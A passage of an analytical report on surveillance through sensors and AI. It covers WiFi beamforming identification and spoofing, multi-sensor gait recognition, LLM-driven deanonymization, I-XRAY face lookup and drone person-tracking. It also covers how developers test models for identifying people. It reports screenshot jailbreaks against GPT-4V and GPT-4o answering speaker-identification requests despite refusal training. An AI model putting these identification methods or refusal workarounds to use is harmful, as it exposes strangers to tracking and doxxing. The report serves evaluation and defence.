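The 0.5% false-alarm rate is an assumption. BFId's error rate is also 0.5%, but it measures how often the network confuses one enrolled person with another, which is weak evidence of how often it would mistake a stranger for an enrolled person. If one enrolled person also walks past and the system recognises them, the attacker gets 51 alerts, only one of which is correct. With a stricter threshold, the system would raise fewer false alarms but miss more of the people the attacker is looking for.

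The size of the database matters as well. The example assumes a 0.5% chance that a stranger matches anyone in the database. If a stranger instead had an independent 0.5% chance of matching each of the 161 people, the chance of at least one false match would be about 55%.

These numbers are much less reassuring for a private home. If a house has 20 unfamiliar visitors a month, a false-match rate of 0.5% per visitor produces an average of one false alarm every ten months. Tracking when a particular person is at home is therefore easier than finding one protester in a crowd, although a government might be willing to stop 50 innocent people to find that protester.

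Researchers could make a first measurement of how often the system falsely matches strangers by using the existing data, which KIT offers for non-commercial research on its *BFId Dataset* page. They could train the system on 100 people and treat 50 others as strangers. Even if it falsely matched none of the 50, the true rate could still be nearly 6%, at the 95% confidence level. Todt and colleagues say that studying large organisations or cities would take recordings of thousands of people, which they think would require help from industry.

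### What a general-purpose model could add

BFId used no general-purpose model, so testing GPT, Claude or Gemini before release would not have revealed this ability. The researchers trained a standard neural network on a large set of recordings from a data source that earlier identification studies had overlooked. To anticipate the result, an evaluator would have had to start with the signal and ask what a model trained on it could do.

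A general-purpose model could still make the attack easier or more harmful. As with RuView, a coding agent could probably write much of the software but could not supply the recordings.

A language model might add more after the match. BFId's output amounts to "person 87 walked past at 18:04". To find out who person 87 is, someone must compare many such entries with other records, such as social media posts or a list of meetings. Language models are good at this. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) gave AI agents anonymous film ratings from Netflix, a classic test of whether removing names protects people. With the least information per person, the agents identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for the established matching method. In another of the paper's tests, Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases even though the prompt presented the task as harmless.

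In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an agent internet access and the pseudonymous profiles of users of the Hacker News forum. The agent identified users with few false matches, doing work that would take a dedicated human investigator hours.

Like the Netflix data, a log of WiFi matches contains a few dated entries per person and no names. But neither study used WiFi matches, so their results don't show how much a model would add to BFId. To measure this, researchers could give a model records about volunteers and a log with a realistic share of false matches, then compare the names it found with those found by a simple matching program. The false matches are important because they test whether the model discards an entry when the records place person 87 in another city that evening, or invents a plausible reason for the visit.

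### Encryption and the new sensing standard

Todt and colleagues argue that either the 802.11bf amendment to the WiFi standard should add effective privacy protection against this kind of identification, or WiFi should drop beamforming altogether. The amendment lets WiFi devices request sensing measurements from one another, for uses such as detecting whether someone is in a room.

The researchers presented the BFId paper in October 2025, after the 802.11bf amendment was finished. The IEEE 802.11 Working Group, which writes the WiFi standard, lists the amendment's publication date as 26 September 2025. The paper describes 802.11bf as a planned standard "without any privacy protections", which is too strong, because the text published by IEEE (2025) defines both ordinary and protected sensing reports. The working group had discussed this for years. In an email to colleagues, *TGbf meeting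 on February 7, 8, 10*, Chaoming (2022) argued that sensing needed both public and protected messages.

The protected form is unlikely to stop BFId, though, because the attack reads ordinary beamforming reports rather than the new sensing reports. *Path to Diversity* (2026), a technical introduction to WiFi sensing published after the amendment, still describes BFI as unencrypted and lists attacks that could use it to detect whether a room is occupied or infer keystrokes. The new sensing reports can also contain CSI itself, which has so far been hard to obtain because it requires special firmware. If a device sends these reports in the ordinary form, an eavesdropper could get CSI without that firmware.

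Encrypting every report would not stop an eavesdropper with the right card from measuring the radio signal directly. *An Overview on IEEE 802.11bf* (2022) distinguishes between overhearing a report and overhearing the signal. One proposed defence against overhearing the signal would replace the known pattern in the test packet with a secret one, so that outsiders calculate the wrong CSI. According to a message on the IEEE 802.11bf mailing list, *Offline sensing security requirements session*, participants at one meeting agreed that it made no sense to adopt such mechanisms until they understood the threats better.

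A separate privacy amendment, 802.11bi, came out on 23 October 2026. It grew out of work on phones that change their broadcast address to avoid tracking. Changing addresses would make it harder to label recordings the way Todt and colleagues suggest, but a person's walk would still affect the beamforming reports.

Meanwhile, researchers have found another use for unencrypted BFI. Some experimental security systems check a device's or person's identity by measuring CSI. In April 2026, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Beamforming Feedback as a Novel Attack Surface for Wi-Fi Physical-Layer Security*, described BFIAttack, which reconstructs the CSI from overheard BFI and then sends signals shaped to imitate it. If the device that sends the reports has one antenna, the calculation is simple:

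b = a × σ

Here b is the strength of the signal from one router antenna, a is that antenna's share of the total, which the attacker gets from the BFI, and σ is the overall strength. BFI leaves out σ, but the attacker can estimate it from the average signal quality, which the device sends with the BFI, also unencrypted. BFIAttack succeeded on the first try more than 93% of the time against such devices. With several antennas there is no exact solution, so the attack searches for plausible ones and discards those that don't fit the distance between the devices. This method succeeded within five tries 73% of the time. A door lock that recognises its owner's walk from CSI could therefore be vulnerable to an attacker who records the owner's WiFi traffic.

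The available defences all have drawbacks. Todt and colleagues point out that encrypting BFI would require a change to the standard and might make devices incompatible. It also would not keep out anyone who knows the network's password, which in a café may include every customer. Requesting reports less often hardly helps, since BFId works with fewer of them. Adding noise can point the beam in the wrong direction and slow the network down. In *Protecting Human Activity Signatures in Compressed IEEE 802.11 CSI Feedback*, Seif and colleagues (2025) propose a way to obscure the angles with a mathematical privacy guarantee while keeping the existing message format. In simulation, beamforming worked almost as well as before, but they have not yet shown that the method would stop a system like BFId from recognising a real person.

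## MMGait: gait recognition with five kinds of sensor

BFId could only choose between people whose walks were in its training data. Most gait recognition systems, which identify people by how they walk, can add a new person from a single recording. *MMGait* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared five sensors for gait recognition: a colour camera, an infrared camera, a depth camera, a lidar and a radar. No sensor beat the colour camera when people wore the same clothes throughout. When they changed clothes, the infrared camera, the lidar and the depth camera all did much better than the colour camera.

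### From a walk to a list of numbers

A gait recognition network turns a recording of somebody walking into a list of numbers, often several thousand of them. Two recordings of the same person should produce similar lists. To enrol somebody, the system stores their list. To identify a walker, it computes a new list and looks for the nearest stored one, usually by straight-line distance:

d(q, g) = √Σ(qᵢ − gᵢ)²

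Here q is the new list and g is a stored one. Suppose each list has two numbers. The new recording gives (3, 4), and the system has stored (3, 5) for Ana and (6, 8) for Ben. The distance to Ana's list is 1 and the distance to Ben's is 5, so the system identifies the person as Ana.

The network learns to produce useful lists by comparing recordings in threes. Two of them, a and p, show the same person, and the third, n, shows somebody else. Training reduces this quantity:

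L = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

The margin m is a small fixed number. L is zero when the other person's recording is at least m further from a than the matching recording is. The network learns to compare walks instead of choosing from a fixed set of names, so it can handle people it has never seen.

The usual score is rank-1 accuracy, the share of searches in which the nearest stored recording belongs to the right person. As in the BFId test, everyone searched for has a stored recording.

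### The same walks, five sensors

Wang and colleagues recorded 725 people over a month. The route was shaped like a five-pointed star, so the sensors recorded each person from ten directions. Everyone walked it four times: twice normally, once with their own backpack, and once after changing both their top and their trousers or skirt. They trained the networks on 200 people and tested them on the other 525. For the test, they stored each person's first normal walk and used the other three to search for a match, always comparing recordings from different directions. A random guess would pick the right person about 0.2% of the time.

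| Sensor | Same clothes | Backpack | Changed clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 99.7% | 99.1% | 60.7% |
| Infrared camera | 99.7% | 99.0% | 78.8% |
| Lidar | 97.0% | 94.8% | 76.6% |
| Depth camera | 95.1% | 91.0% | 70.3% |
| 4D radar | 39.5% | 31.6% | 28.3% |

The colour camera's 99.7% probably comes partly from recognising clothes. A red jacket helps the network identify someone who wears it in both recordings, but can mislead it when somebody else wears something similar. Clothes still affected the results when the network received only black-and-white outlines from the same camera. It scored 98.5% with the same clothes and 61.0% with different ones, since a long coat changes the outline too. Stick figures, which show little except the positions of the joints, scored 84.7% and 51.2%, so the walk itself seems to identify fewer people than the name "gait recognition" suggests.

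The infrared camera in this test recorded near-infrared light, not body heat. Wang and colleagues think it did well because differences in colour and texture are weaker in near-infrared, while the structure of the body remains visible. Outlines from the infrared camera scored only 46.7% after a change of clothes, so a lot of the useful information was inside the outline. The software that drew the outlines also lowered the score, because it had learned from colour images and made more mistakes on infrared ones. Face recognition is unlikely to explain much of the infrared result, because the researchers shrank every picture to 64 × 64 pixels, which leaves roughly eight pixels for the height of a head.

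Depth cameras and lidar measure distance, so they record the shape of the body and the clothes but not their colour. The radar also measures position, but it returns too few points to show much of a body's shape. Even so, its 28.3% is about 150 times the rate expected from guessing.

The scores reflect differences between recognition networks as well as between sensors. The colour, infrared and depth scores come from GaitBase, which processes pictures, while the lidar and radar scores come from LidarGait++, which processes points in space. When the researchers converted the lidar points into pictures and ran GaitBase on them, accuracy with changed clothes was 74.5%, almost 14 percentage points above the colour camera. Most of lidar's advantage therefore came from the sensor. Radar was more sensitive to the change of network and format, with accuracy falling from 28.3% to 16.0%.

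### When the database grows

In September, the same group published a larger version in a second paper called *MMGait* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They recorded more volunteers, bringing the total to 1,015 people, 715 of them in the test set. They also gave pictures from all five sensors to networks of the same design, which makes the sensors easier to compare.

Their most useful change was to search two databases. The small one held two normal walks per person from a single direction, or about 1,430 recordings. The large one added every recording of everyone except the person they were looking for, up to about 28,600. Both contained the same 715 people, but the large one had many more plausible wrong answers, such as another person walking in the same direction as the person in the search.

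| Sensor, changed clothes | Small database | Large database |
|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 58.3% | 38.5% |
| Infrared camera | 76.1% | 54.8% |
| Lidar | 79.4% | 55.6% |
| Depth camera | 73.7% | 42.9% |
| 4D radar | 11.2% | 1.2% |

Infrared and lidar kept most of their lead over colour in the large database, but the depth camera's lead shrank from about 15 points to 4. Someone who tested only on the small database would have greatly overestimated what a depth camera adds.

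The ranking was also different when people carried a backpack but wore the same clothes. In the large database, the colour camera scored 99.2%, lidar 83.9% and the depth camera 72.6%. Replacing a colour camera with lidar would make it harder to follow somebody through a station for ten minutes, but easier to recognise them the next day in different clothes. A real station would also record far more than 715 people, so these scores would probably be lower there.

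### Enrolled by one device, seen by another

A system can also match a recording from one sensor against a database made with another. For this, Wang and colleagues trained networks with separate first layers for each sensor and shared later layers. In each group of three recordings, a came from one sensor, and p and n came from the other. The networks therefore had to produce similar lists of numbers for a person's outline on camera and their shape in lidar.

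These are the results of searching with outlines from the colour camera:

| Sensor used for the database | Same clothes | Changed clothes |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared camera | 95.7% | 45.3% |
| Lidar | 76.8% | 35.6% |
| Depth camera | 76.1% | 30.1% |
| 4D radar | 3.6% | 2.2% |

The reverse direction worked about as well. Searching with lidar in a database of camera outlines, for example, gave 75.8% with the same clothes.

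So a sensor that doesn't take normal pictures isn't necessarily anonymous. Suppose a shopping centre counts visitors with lidar because lidar doesn't photograph their faces. If the same company has camera footage of a customer, it could search the lidar recordings for that customer's walk, even though nobody enrolled them with a lidar. The network needs training data from people whom both sensors recorded (Wang and colleagues used 200), but the customer need not be one of them.

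Such a search would often fail. In the September test with the large database, searching lidar recordings with camera outlines found the right person 59.6% of the time when they had added a backpack and 24.8% when they had changed clothes. Those rates might be enough to narrow down a list of suspects, but a match is poor evidence that two recordings show the same person. Matching a camera to this radar hardly worked.

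Wang and colleagues also built OmniGait, a single network that handles all five sensors. When people's clothes were unchanged, it was better at cross-sensor matching than the networks they had trained for one pair of sensors, scoring 87.0% rather than 76.1% for colour to depth and 82.4% rather than 76.8% for colour to lidar. They attribute this to training the shared layers on every sensor at once. But after a change of clothes, OmniGait did slightly worse than the paired networks at both tasks. It was also much worse at recognising people with lidar alone, at 43.3% compared with 74.5%.

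OmniGait was much less accurate on recordings from elsewhere. The researchers tested it without further training on SUSTech1K, another dataset recorded with a camera and a lidar. On normal walks, lidar accuracy was 13.7%, compared with 93.1% on their own recordings. Accuracy was 47.2% with camera outlines and 63.9% with outlines and colour pictures combined. WiFi systems also become less accurate in new rooms. A company that wanted to use lidar this way would probably have to collect training data with its own equipment, or at least similar equipment.

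### Several sensors at once

Combining sensors helped most when people had changed clothes. In the April test, camera outlines alone scored 61.0%. Adding stick figures from the same camera raised this to 64.0%, while adding depth raised it to 80.3% and adding lidar raised it to 80.7%. Lidar pictures alone scored 74.5%, so combining them with the outlines improved on the better single input by about six points.

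Radar gave the most surprising result. Hou and colleagues built OmniGait++, which can combine any number of inputs as long as camera outlines are among them. In the large database, when people had changed clothes, it scored 37.8% with outlines alone and 0.9% with radar alone, but 54.7% with both. A test of radar alone would therefore have suggested that it was useless for identifying people. It is not clear why radar helped so much, but it may restore some of the information about body size that is lost when every outline is scaled to the same size.

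OmniGait++ reached 83.5% with nine inputs from all five sensors. Two cameras were enough for most of that score, since outlines from the colour camera and pictures from the infrared camera together reached 75.4%. Both results depend on using the same set of sensors at enrolment and at the later search, which is easy to arrange at an office entrance but much harder across a city.

### Better models for the same camera

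*BiggerGait* (Ye, Fan and colleagues, 2025) recognises people who have changed their clothes without adding a sensor. It uses a colour camera and large vision models that other developers trained for general use. The best results came from DINOv2, which Meta trained on a huge and varied collection of unlabelled images. These models process an image in layers. BiggerGait takes the output of 12 layers, removes the background, passes each output to a small gait network and averages the resulting distances.

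Ye and colleagues tested it on CCPG, a dataset of 200 people in many outfits, with their faces and shoes masked. The table gives rank-1 accuracy after a complete change of clothes, first for systems trained on other people from CCPG and then for systems trained on a different dataset, CCGR-MINI. The last row is IDWorld, a newer system from *Identity World Model* (Ye, Narayan and Patel, 2026).

| System | What it receives | Trained on CCPG | Trained on CCGR-MINI |
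|---|---|---|---|
| GaitBase | Outlines | 71.6% | 20.8% |
| DeepGaitV2 | Outlines | 78.6% | 23.0% |
| BigGait, with DINOv2 | Colour video | 82.6% | 22.9% |
| BiggerGait, with DINOv2 | Colour video | 89.8% | 23.2% |
| IDWorld, with DINOv2 | Colour video | 92.3% | 39.4% |

BiggerGait scored 18 points more than GaitBase when both were trained on CCPG. Wang and colleagues gained about as much by replacing the colour camera with an infrared one, although the two tests used different people and clothes. Part of BiggerGait's improvement may come from the input, because the older systems received only outlines. But BigGait also used colour video and DINOv2, and BiggerGait still scored seven points more, mostly by making better use of that vision model.

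The choice of layer alone made a large difference. A gait network that used DINOv2's last layer scored 80.9%, while one that used the sixth layer scored 89.5%, averaged over four kinds of change in clothing or bags. An evaluator who looked only at the final output would have underestimated how much DINOv2 could reveal about a person's identity. Evaluators have similar elicitation problems with language models, but a better prompt can't solve this one.

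The last column of the table shows that, after training on CCGR-MINI, BiggerGait was hardly better than GaitBase at recognising people in completely new outfits. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which only 9.4% of the pairs of recordings included a change of clothes, and only the top changed. The vision model did help a great deal with new places and cameras. On SUSTech1K, where clothes vary less, BiggerGait scored 93.8% and GaitBase 48.0%.

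IDWorld is meant to fill that gap with artificial pictures. Alibaba's image editor Qwen-Image-2.1 redrew the people in the training videos in plain grey clothes, from the side and from behind. Other software supplied outlines and close-ups of the head. IDWorld then learned to predict, from the original video alone, how a recogniser would represent each of these pictures. After training, it runs without the image editor and takes about 6 milliseconds per frame.

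It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the editor. When the researchers added each kind of picture separately, with a fixed weight, outlines raised accuracy on CCPG by 1.7 points and the grey clothes lowered it by 0.2. The redrawn side views helped more on MEVID, a set of videos from 33 cameras, where they added 7 points. The editor therefore seems to have helped more with awkward camera angles than with clothes. Tests of an image editor before release would probably not reveal that its pictures could be used to train a system to track people between cameras.

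Vision models can also improve the data from other sensors. Poor outlines like those from MMGait's infrared camera are a common problem. In *DINOv2 Driven Gait Representation Learning for Video-Based Visible-Infrared Person Re-identification*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2025) used DINOv2 to draw better ones. Their system matches people between daytime colour video and night-time infrared video.

### Language models and chatbots

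Adding language has helped less so far. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Vocabulary-Guided Gait Recognition*, gave a gait network the names of eight phases of a step, such as "initial contact" and "mid swing". A language model turned each name into numbers, which the gait network used to pick out the matching moments in a walk. On Gait3D, a dataset of people filmed in everyday surroundings, rank-1 accuracy rose from 73.6% to 76.2%.

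Only part of that gain came from the words. The network still reached 74.1% when the researchers replaced the words with numbers it learned itself. On CCPG, average accuracy was 85.5% without the extra parts, 86.9% with the learned numbers and 87.3% with the words. The language model therefore added about two percentage points on the first dataset and less than half a point on CCPG.

Huang and colleagues also showed outlines of walking people to GPT-4o. The model often failed to find details such as the right leg, but it could name the phase of the step accurately. This is weak evidence about whether models can identify people by their gait, because everyone goes through the same phases and GPT-4o is an old model.

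Evaluators could easily test a current chatbot directly by showing it a clip of one volunteer, then clips of five people, including the same volunteer in different clothes, and asking which of the five is the volunteer. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Repeating the test with infrared or lidar pictures of the same walks would measure how much each sensor helps. The evaluators would have to count refusals separately, because a chatbot that declines to identify people may still be able to do it. They should also let the model run code, because it might do much better by downloading OmniGait than by looking at the pictures. OmniGait has only about 10 million parameters, and Wang and colleagues have published the trained network.

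### Who is building these systems

Academic and commercial work on gait recognition overlap. Yongzhen Huang, an author of both MMGait papers and of *Vocabulary-Guided Gait Recognition*, works at Beijing Normal University and at Watrix, a gait recognition company. Two other authors of the vocabulary paper also list Watrix as their employer. These ties make it easier to turn the research into a product, though they don't mean that Watrix sells a system with five sensors.

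Gait recognition is also becoming part of larger systems. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025) describes one that identifies people from far away by combining their face, body shape and gait, and uses BigGait to analyze gait. In such a system, gait only has to improve the result when the face is too blurred or turned away, without having to identify anyone by itself.

The MMGait volunteers gave written consent. Hou and colleagues release the recordings only to researchers who apply for them, forbid uses other than research, and let participants ask for their data to be left out of later releases. The trained OmniGait network is easier to obtain than the recordings, and it can compare the walks of people who were not in the dataset.

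## How developers test a new input when they release it

In most of the cases so far, somebody other than the model's developer connected the sensor. When a developer adds a new kind of input itself, it can test the combination before anyone else uses it. OpenAI did this with images in 2023 and voice in 2024, and published the results in system cards, the reports developers release with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. Both times, it expected people to use the new input to identify strangers. But most of its scores for that risk count how often the model refused to answer, so we can learn little from them about how well the model could have identified people.

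### Images: GPT-4V

GPT-4V was the version of GPT-4 that accepted pictures as well as text. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes six months of limited use before the wider release. Be My Eyes, which makes tools for blind people, began with nearly 200 testers in March 2023 and had 16,000 by September, who were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day. Testers repeatedly asked for descriptions of people's faces, an ability that worried OpenAI. OpenAI planned to let the tool describe faces without naming anyone. It also studied samples of requests from other early users to see how they were using the model to identify people, get medical advice and solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots.

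OpenAI then ran two kinds of numerical test. Refusal tests measure how often the model declines risky requests. Accuracy tests measure how often it picks the right answer to a question from five options.

To test whether GPT-4V would name people, OpenAI used public collections of photographs of celebrities and members of Congress, and pictures of employees to represent less public people. After training, the model refused more than 98% of these requests, and its accuracy fell to 0%. There were five options to choose from, so a model that recognised nobody but always picked one would be right about 20% of the time. The 0% score is therefore a result of refusals and doesn't show how many of the people the model could have named.

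OpenAI also measured how well the model could match a person to a reference photograph and name prominent celebrities and politicians from a single picture. Those results are in a chart in the card's appendix. The main text gives only the results after OpenAI trained the model to refuse.

OpenAI measured how accurately GPT-4V recognised people's gender, age and race, mainly to check that it was equally accurate for different groups. It then trained the model to refuse most questions about these traits. It also trained the model to refuse requests for "ungrounded inferences", or guesses that the picture can't support, such as what job a woman has. In OpenAI's final tests, the model refused all requests for such guesses.

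OpenAI did report how well GPT-4V could work out where a photograph was taken. The model could often name the city but usually couldn't narrow the location further. OpenAI thought this made it less likely that someone could find a person's precise location "via the model alone". But someone could compare the photograph with street-level pictures of the city the model named, and a current agent with web access might do the comparison for them.

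Medical scans were the closest OpenAI came to testing a sensor other than an ordinary camera. Medically trained red teamers, people a developer asks to look for harmful or faulty behaviour, found that GPT-4V sometimes answered a question about a scan correctly and then got the same question wrong. It could also confuse the patient's left and right. OpenAI concluded that the model was unfit for any medical use, but the GPT-4V system card gives no accuracy rate for scans.

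OpenAI did not repeat every earlier test with pictures. For several severe risks, including chemical and biological weapons, it relied on the results for GPT-4 because it judged that image input did not meaningfully change what the model could do. Developers have to make this kind of judgement about any new sensor, since repeating every test is expensive. Some evidence supported OpenAI's judgement in 2023, because GPT-4V misidentified several drugs from pictures of their chemical structure. But the judgement depends on how well the model reads the new input, so it may not hold for the next model.

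### Voice: GPT-4o

GPT-4o processes sound directly, without turning it into a transcript, so it can pick up a speaker's accent and tone as well as their words. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), more than 100 outside red teamers, speaking 45 languages between them, tested it from March to June 2024. They used an internal tool for the first three rounds and the iPhone app for the last, which let them test the system as customers would use it. OpenAI turned many of the problems they found into numerical tests.

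OpenAI made much of the other test material by having Voice Engine, its speech generator, read existing text tests aloud. This is an easy way to adapt old tests to a new input, but OpenAI acknowledges that synthetic speech may leave out background noise, unusual intonation and people talking over each other. A developer that simulated radar or WiFi recordings would have a similar problem.

OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by voice but to answer when the words themselves give the speaker away. If somebody reads out "four score and seven years ago", the model should name Abraham Lincoln. If a celebrity says an ordinary sentence, it should decline. The scores for an early version and the released one were:

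| Test | Early version | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to identify a speaker by voice | 83% | 98% |
| Answers when it should, as with a famous quotation | 70% | 83% |
| Handles questions about personal traits correctly | 60% | 84% |

The last row combines questions GPT-4o should refuse, such as how intelligent a speaker is, with questions it may answer if it hedges, such as whether a speaker sounds British. About one response in six was still wrong, and the combined score doesn't separate intrusive guesses from unnecessary refusals. None of the three scores measures how often GPT-4o could correctly name a speaker from their voice.

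Testers also found that, on rare occasions, GPT-4o unexpectedly began to imitate the user's voice. OpenAI added a separate program that checks the voice while the model is talking and stops the model if the voice departs from the approved ones. In the company's tests, this program caught every meaningful departure. Testers are more likely to find such problems if they have time to use the new feature freely than if they only work through a list of expected risks.

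OpenAI notes that most of the tests for the most severe risks, along with the assessments by outside organisations, focused on text and images rather than sound.

### Why a refusal is not an inability

Suppose a model refuses a share r of requests to identify someone, and names the right person in a share a of the cases where it does answer. The share of all requests that end in a correct name is:

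s = (1 − r) × a

Suppose two models both refuse 98% of requests to identify people. If they always answered, the first would identify 90% of people correctly and the second 5%. In normal use they identify 1.8% and 0.1%, so both look safe. But if somebody finds a way around the refusals, the first model will identify 90% of people. A capability evaluation should therefore measure how accurate a model is when it answers, which a refusal test does not measure.

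*The Model Hears You* (2025) tested GPT-4o on recordings from YouTube videos published after its training data ended. The model mostly complied when asked to name the speaker, and its accuracy reached 100% for some speakers. OpenAI's 98% figure did not hold for these requests, though it may well have been correct for the ones OpenAI tested.

The refusals were also inconsistent. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025) gave the model two sets of questions that amounted to the same task, deciding whether two recordings came from the same person. GPT-4o tended to refuse one set and answer the other. An evaluator who used only the set it tended to refuse could easily have concluded that the model could not compare voices.

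Some tests do measure whether models can tell voices apart. *HEAR Who Said What* (2026) checks whether models that accept audio can count the speakers in a recording, or pick out which of five voices spoke a given sentence, where guessing would be right 20% of the time. The benchmark is meant to measure how well models follow a conversation, but an eavesdropper would also need to compare voices.

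Refusals still help, because most people who are idly curious about a stranger will give up when a chatbot declines. But refusals offer much less protection when people can download a model and retrain it, and they are irrelevant to a specialised model like Whisper, which transcribes whatever it receives.

A developer adding a new sensor also needs to know whether refusals a model learned on one input carry over to another. OpenAI's evidence is mixed. Its tests of GPT-4V included screenshots of written instructions designed to get around the model's safety training. One such screenshot worked on an early version, and OpenAI needed further training and a separate refusal system to reach its target of refusing every request in a set of these screenshots. With GPT-4o, refusals learned from text carried over well to speech. But speech and screenshots both contain words, and a lidar recording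 of someone walking does not. The recording also looks little like a photograph of a face, so a model trained to refuse questions about faces may not treat a question about the recording as a request to identify a person.

### I-XRAY: glasses, a face search and a language model

Refusals matter even less when another part of the system does the identifying. In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, demonstrated I-XRAY, a system that looked up strangers as someone wearing smart glasses walked past them. According to 404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses*, it automatically used a person's face to find their name, phone number and home address. Engadget's *Students used Meta's smart glasses to automatically dox strangers via Instagram streams* adds that it could find people's occupations, relatives and parts of their Social Security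 numbers.

The system took a picture of a person from Meta's camera glasses and used PimEyes, a commercial search engine for faces, to find other pictures of that person on the web. A language model then helped extract a name and other details from the results. The students combined these details with public databases of personal information.

PimEyes identified the people the students photographed. Without it, the students would have had only a photograph of a stranger. The glasses were the new sensor, but they made the camera harder to notice and did not add a new kind of measurement. Engadget notes that various cameras would have worked, and that the students chose these because they look almost like ordinary glasses. The language model automated clerical work that a patient person could have done by hand, which made it practical to look people up in passing.

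The language model in I-XRAY read web pages and picked out a name, which looks like an ordinary office task. It never had to recognise a face, so I-XRAY would still have worked if the model's developer had trained it to refuse every question about who is in a photograph. A test of the model's own face recognition would also have missed the risk, whatever the score. To find the risk, an evaluator would have had to give the model a face-search tool and measure how much faster or more often the whole system identified people than someone using the same tool by hand.

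Such a test would probably have shown a larger gain in speed than in accuracy. Speed still matters for privacy, because few people would spend half an hour researching each stranger on a train, but many might glance at a result that appears in about a minute.

### OpenAI's system cards in autumn 2026

Images are now a routine part of OpenAI's release tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has a short section on vision. The tests combine pictures and text into requests that OpenAI's rules forbid, and measure how often the model responds safely. Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. It did worse in the hate category, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

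These tests measure how the model behaves rather than how well it interprets images. A model might give a safe answer because it couldn't make out the picture, or because it recognised everything in it and declined to help. The section doesn't describe any test of whether Astra can recognise a person or work out where a photograph was taken, abilities OpenAI had measured for GPT-4V three years earlier. It also doesn't describe any test with infrared or radar images.

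OpenAI introduced these tests with ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer, and ran them again on GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Two OpenAI documents from October 2026, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, also have sections on vision. Reusing a test makes it easy to compare successive models, but it won't reveal risks the test's designers did not anticipate.

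The first nine chapters of OpenAI's Astra card cover subjects such as jailbreaks, health advice and alignment. Images are the only sensor input with their own heading in those chapters. No heading mentions WiFi, radar, infrared or gait, although a broader heading could cover a test of one of them. Audio has no heading either, but that doesn't mean OpenAI has stopped testing it, since the company's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate card for GPT-Live-1.1, one of its voice models.

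OpenAI does test ability in other areas. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) divides its assessment of dangerous capabilities into biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, Astra had already reached the level OpenAI calls Critical, meaning that with suitable tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI established this by testing what Astra could do. A similar test for sensing would measure how many people a model can pick out from a set of lidar recordings, whether or not it normally agrees to try.

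These cards all come from OpenAI, and Anthropic and Google may test different inputs in theirs. European rules and a developer's own safety framework partly determine what it has to test.

### Robots and drones

Anthropic has measured more directly what its models can do with sensors, in experiments that it published separately from its system cards. The robot-dog experiment from August 2025 was an uplift study, a randomised comparison of people working with and without a model. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. Ilie and colleagues later repeated the experiment with Claude working alone.

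The results for individual tasks, more than the totals, show that Claude's advantage was mainly in connecting the sensors. The team without Claude got usable lidar data only near the end of the day. But once it had a video feed, it was faster than the other team at writing its program to steer the robot and at working out how to track the robot's position. A developer can't see that kind of advantage by testing a model on text and photographs.

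The experiment may have overstated how much Claude helped. The participants were Anthropic employees who used Claude every day, and the four who had to work without it said this felt strange. Anthropic expects a smaller difference among people less used to AI.

The repeat in June 2026 is stronger evidence, because Claude Opus 4.7 did the work itself. Ilie and colleagues ran the model three times, and it took an average of 12 minutes to complete five tasks, including detecting the ball. The team that used Claude had taken 264 minutes to do the same tasks. The model wrote about a tenth as much code as that team, and its times varied little between runs. But this was a commercial robot with plenty of information online, some of it wrong. A home-made radar with no manual would be a harder test, because receiving data from a sensor is easier than interpreting it. In *OctoSense*, for example, the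 coding agent discarded half of the WiFi spectrum.

Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 had already included a robotics test, but as a measure of the model's ability to do AI research. The test was whether Claude could train a controller for a simulated robot dog, which it couldn't yet do without help. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) later gave several language models control of simulated robots, a robotic arm and a real robot dog, and varied how directly the models had to command the motors.

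The test closest to surveillance is Drone-Bench, which Anthropic's *Project Pilot* describes. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, wanted to know whether a model could fly a drone through an office, find a particular person from a photograph of their face and follow them. It split the job into five parts that it could run in simulation:

- build a map of the office from video
- work out where the drone is on the map
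- fly from one room to another
- spot the right person in the drone's video
- keep them in view as they move

For each part, Andon Labs wrote its own solution with the help of coding agents and used the result as a baseline. It has not given Anthropic access to the benchmark, which makes it harder for Anthropic to train its models for it.

Andon Labs tested 15 models from three developers. The best was Claude Fable 5, which matched or beat the baseline on four of the five parts in at least one of ten simulated runs. Its average run did so on three. Across the models, average performance was about six months behind the best run. The best run better indicates a model's upper limit, but someone deciding whether to rely on the drone would care more about the average.

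Building the map was the remaining obstacle, with a score of about 47% of the baseline. On a real drone, Fable 5 detected and followed its target better than the baseline did, but it couldn't get from room to room, and it once flew at a wall that it had mistaken for a doorway. Someone who tested only the complete job would have recorded a failure, and might have been surprised when a later model with better map-building succeeded.

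In Drone-Bench, Andon Labs also scores how well the model's detector finds the person shown in a photograph. A refusal test like GPT-4V's would miss this. OpenAI trained GPT-4V to decline when a user uploads two photographs and asks whether they show the same person, but in Drone-Bench the model builds a detector that makes the comparison.

The hardware need not be expensive. OODA Loop's *AI wrote the code to make a $100 drone stalk a person* describes a consumer drone following someone around a house with software that AI models had helped write. But the conditions in Drone-Bench were easy. The drones flew slowly, the tests used one office floor plan and a few people, and Andon Labs did not try crowds or outdoor flights. The drone also identified its target by face from an ordinary camera, so the tests did not measure how well the same models would do with a thermal camera in the dark.

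## What the EU Code of Practice and company safety frameworks require

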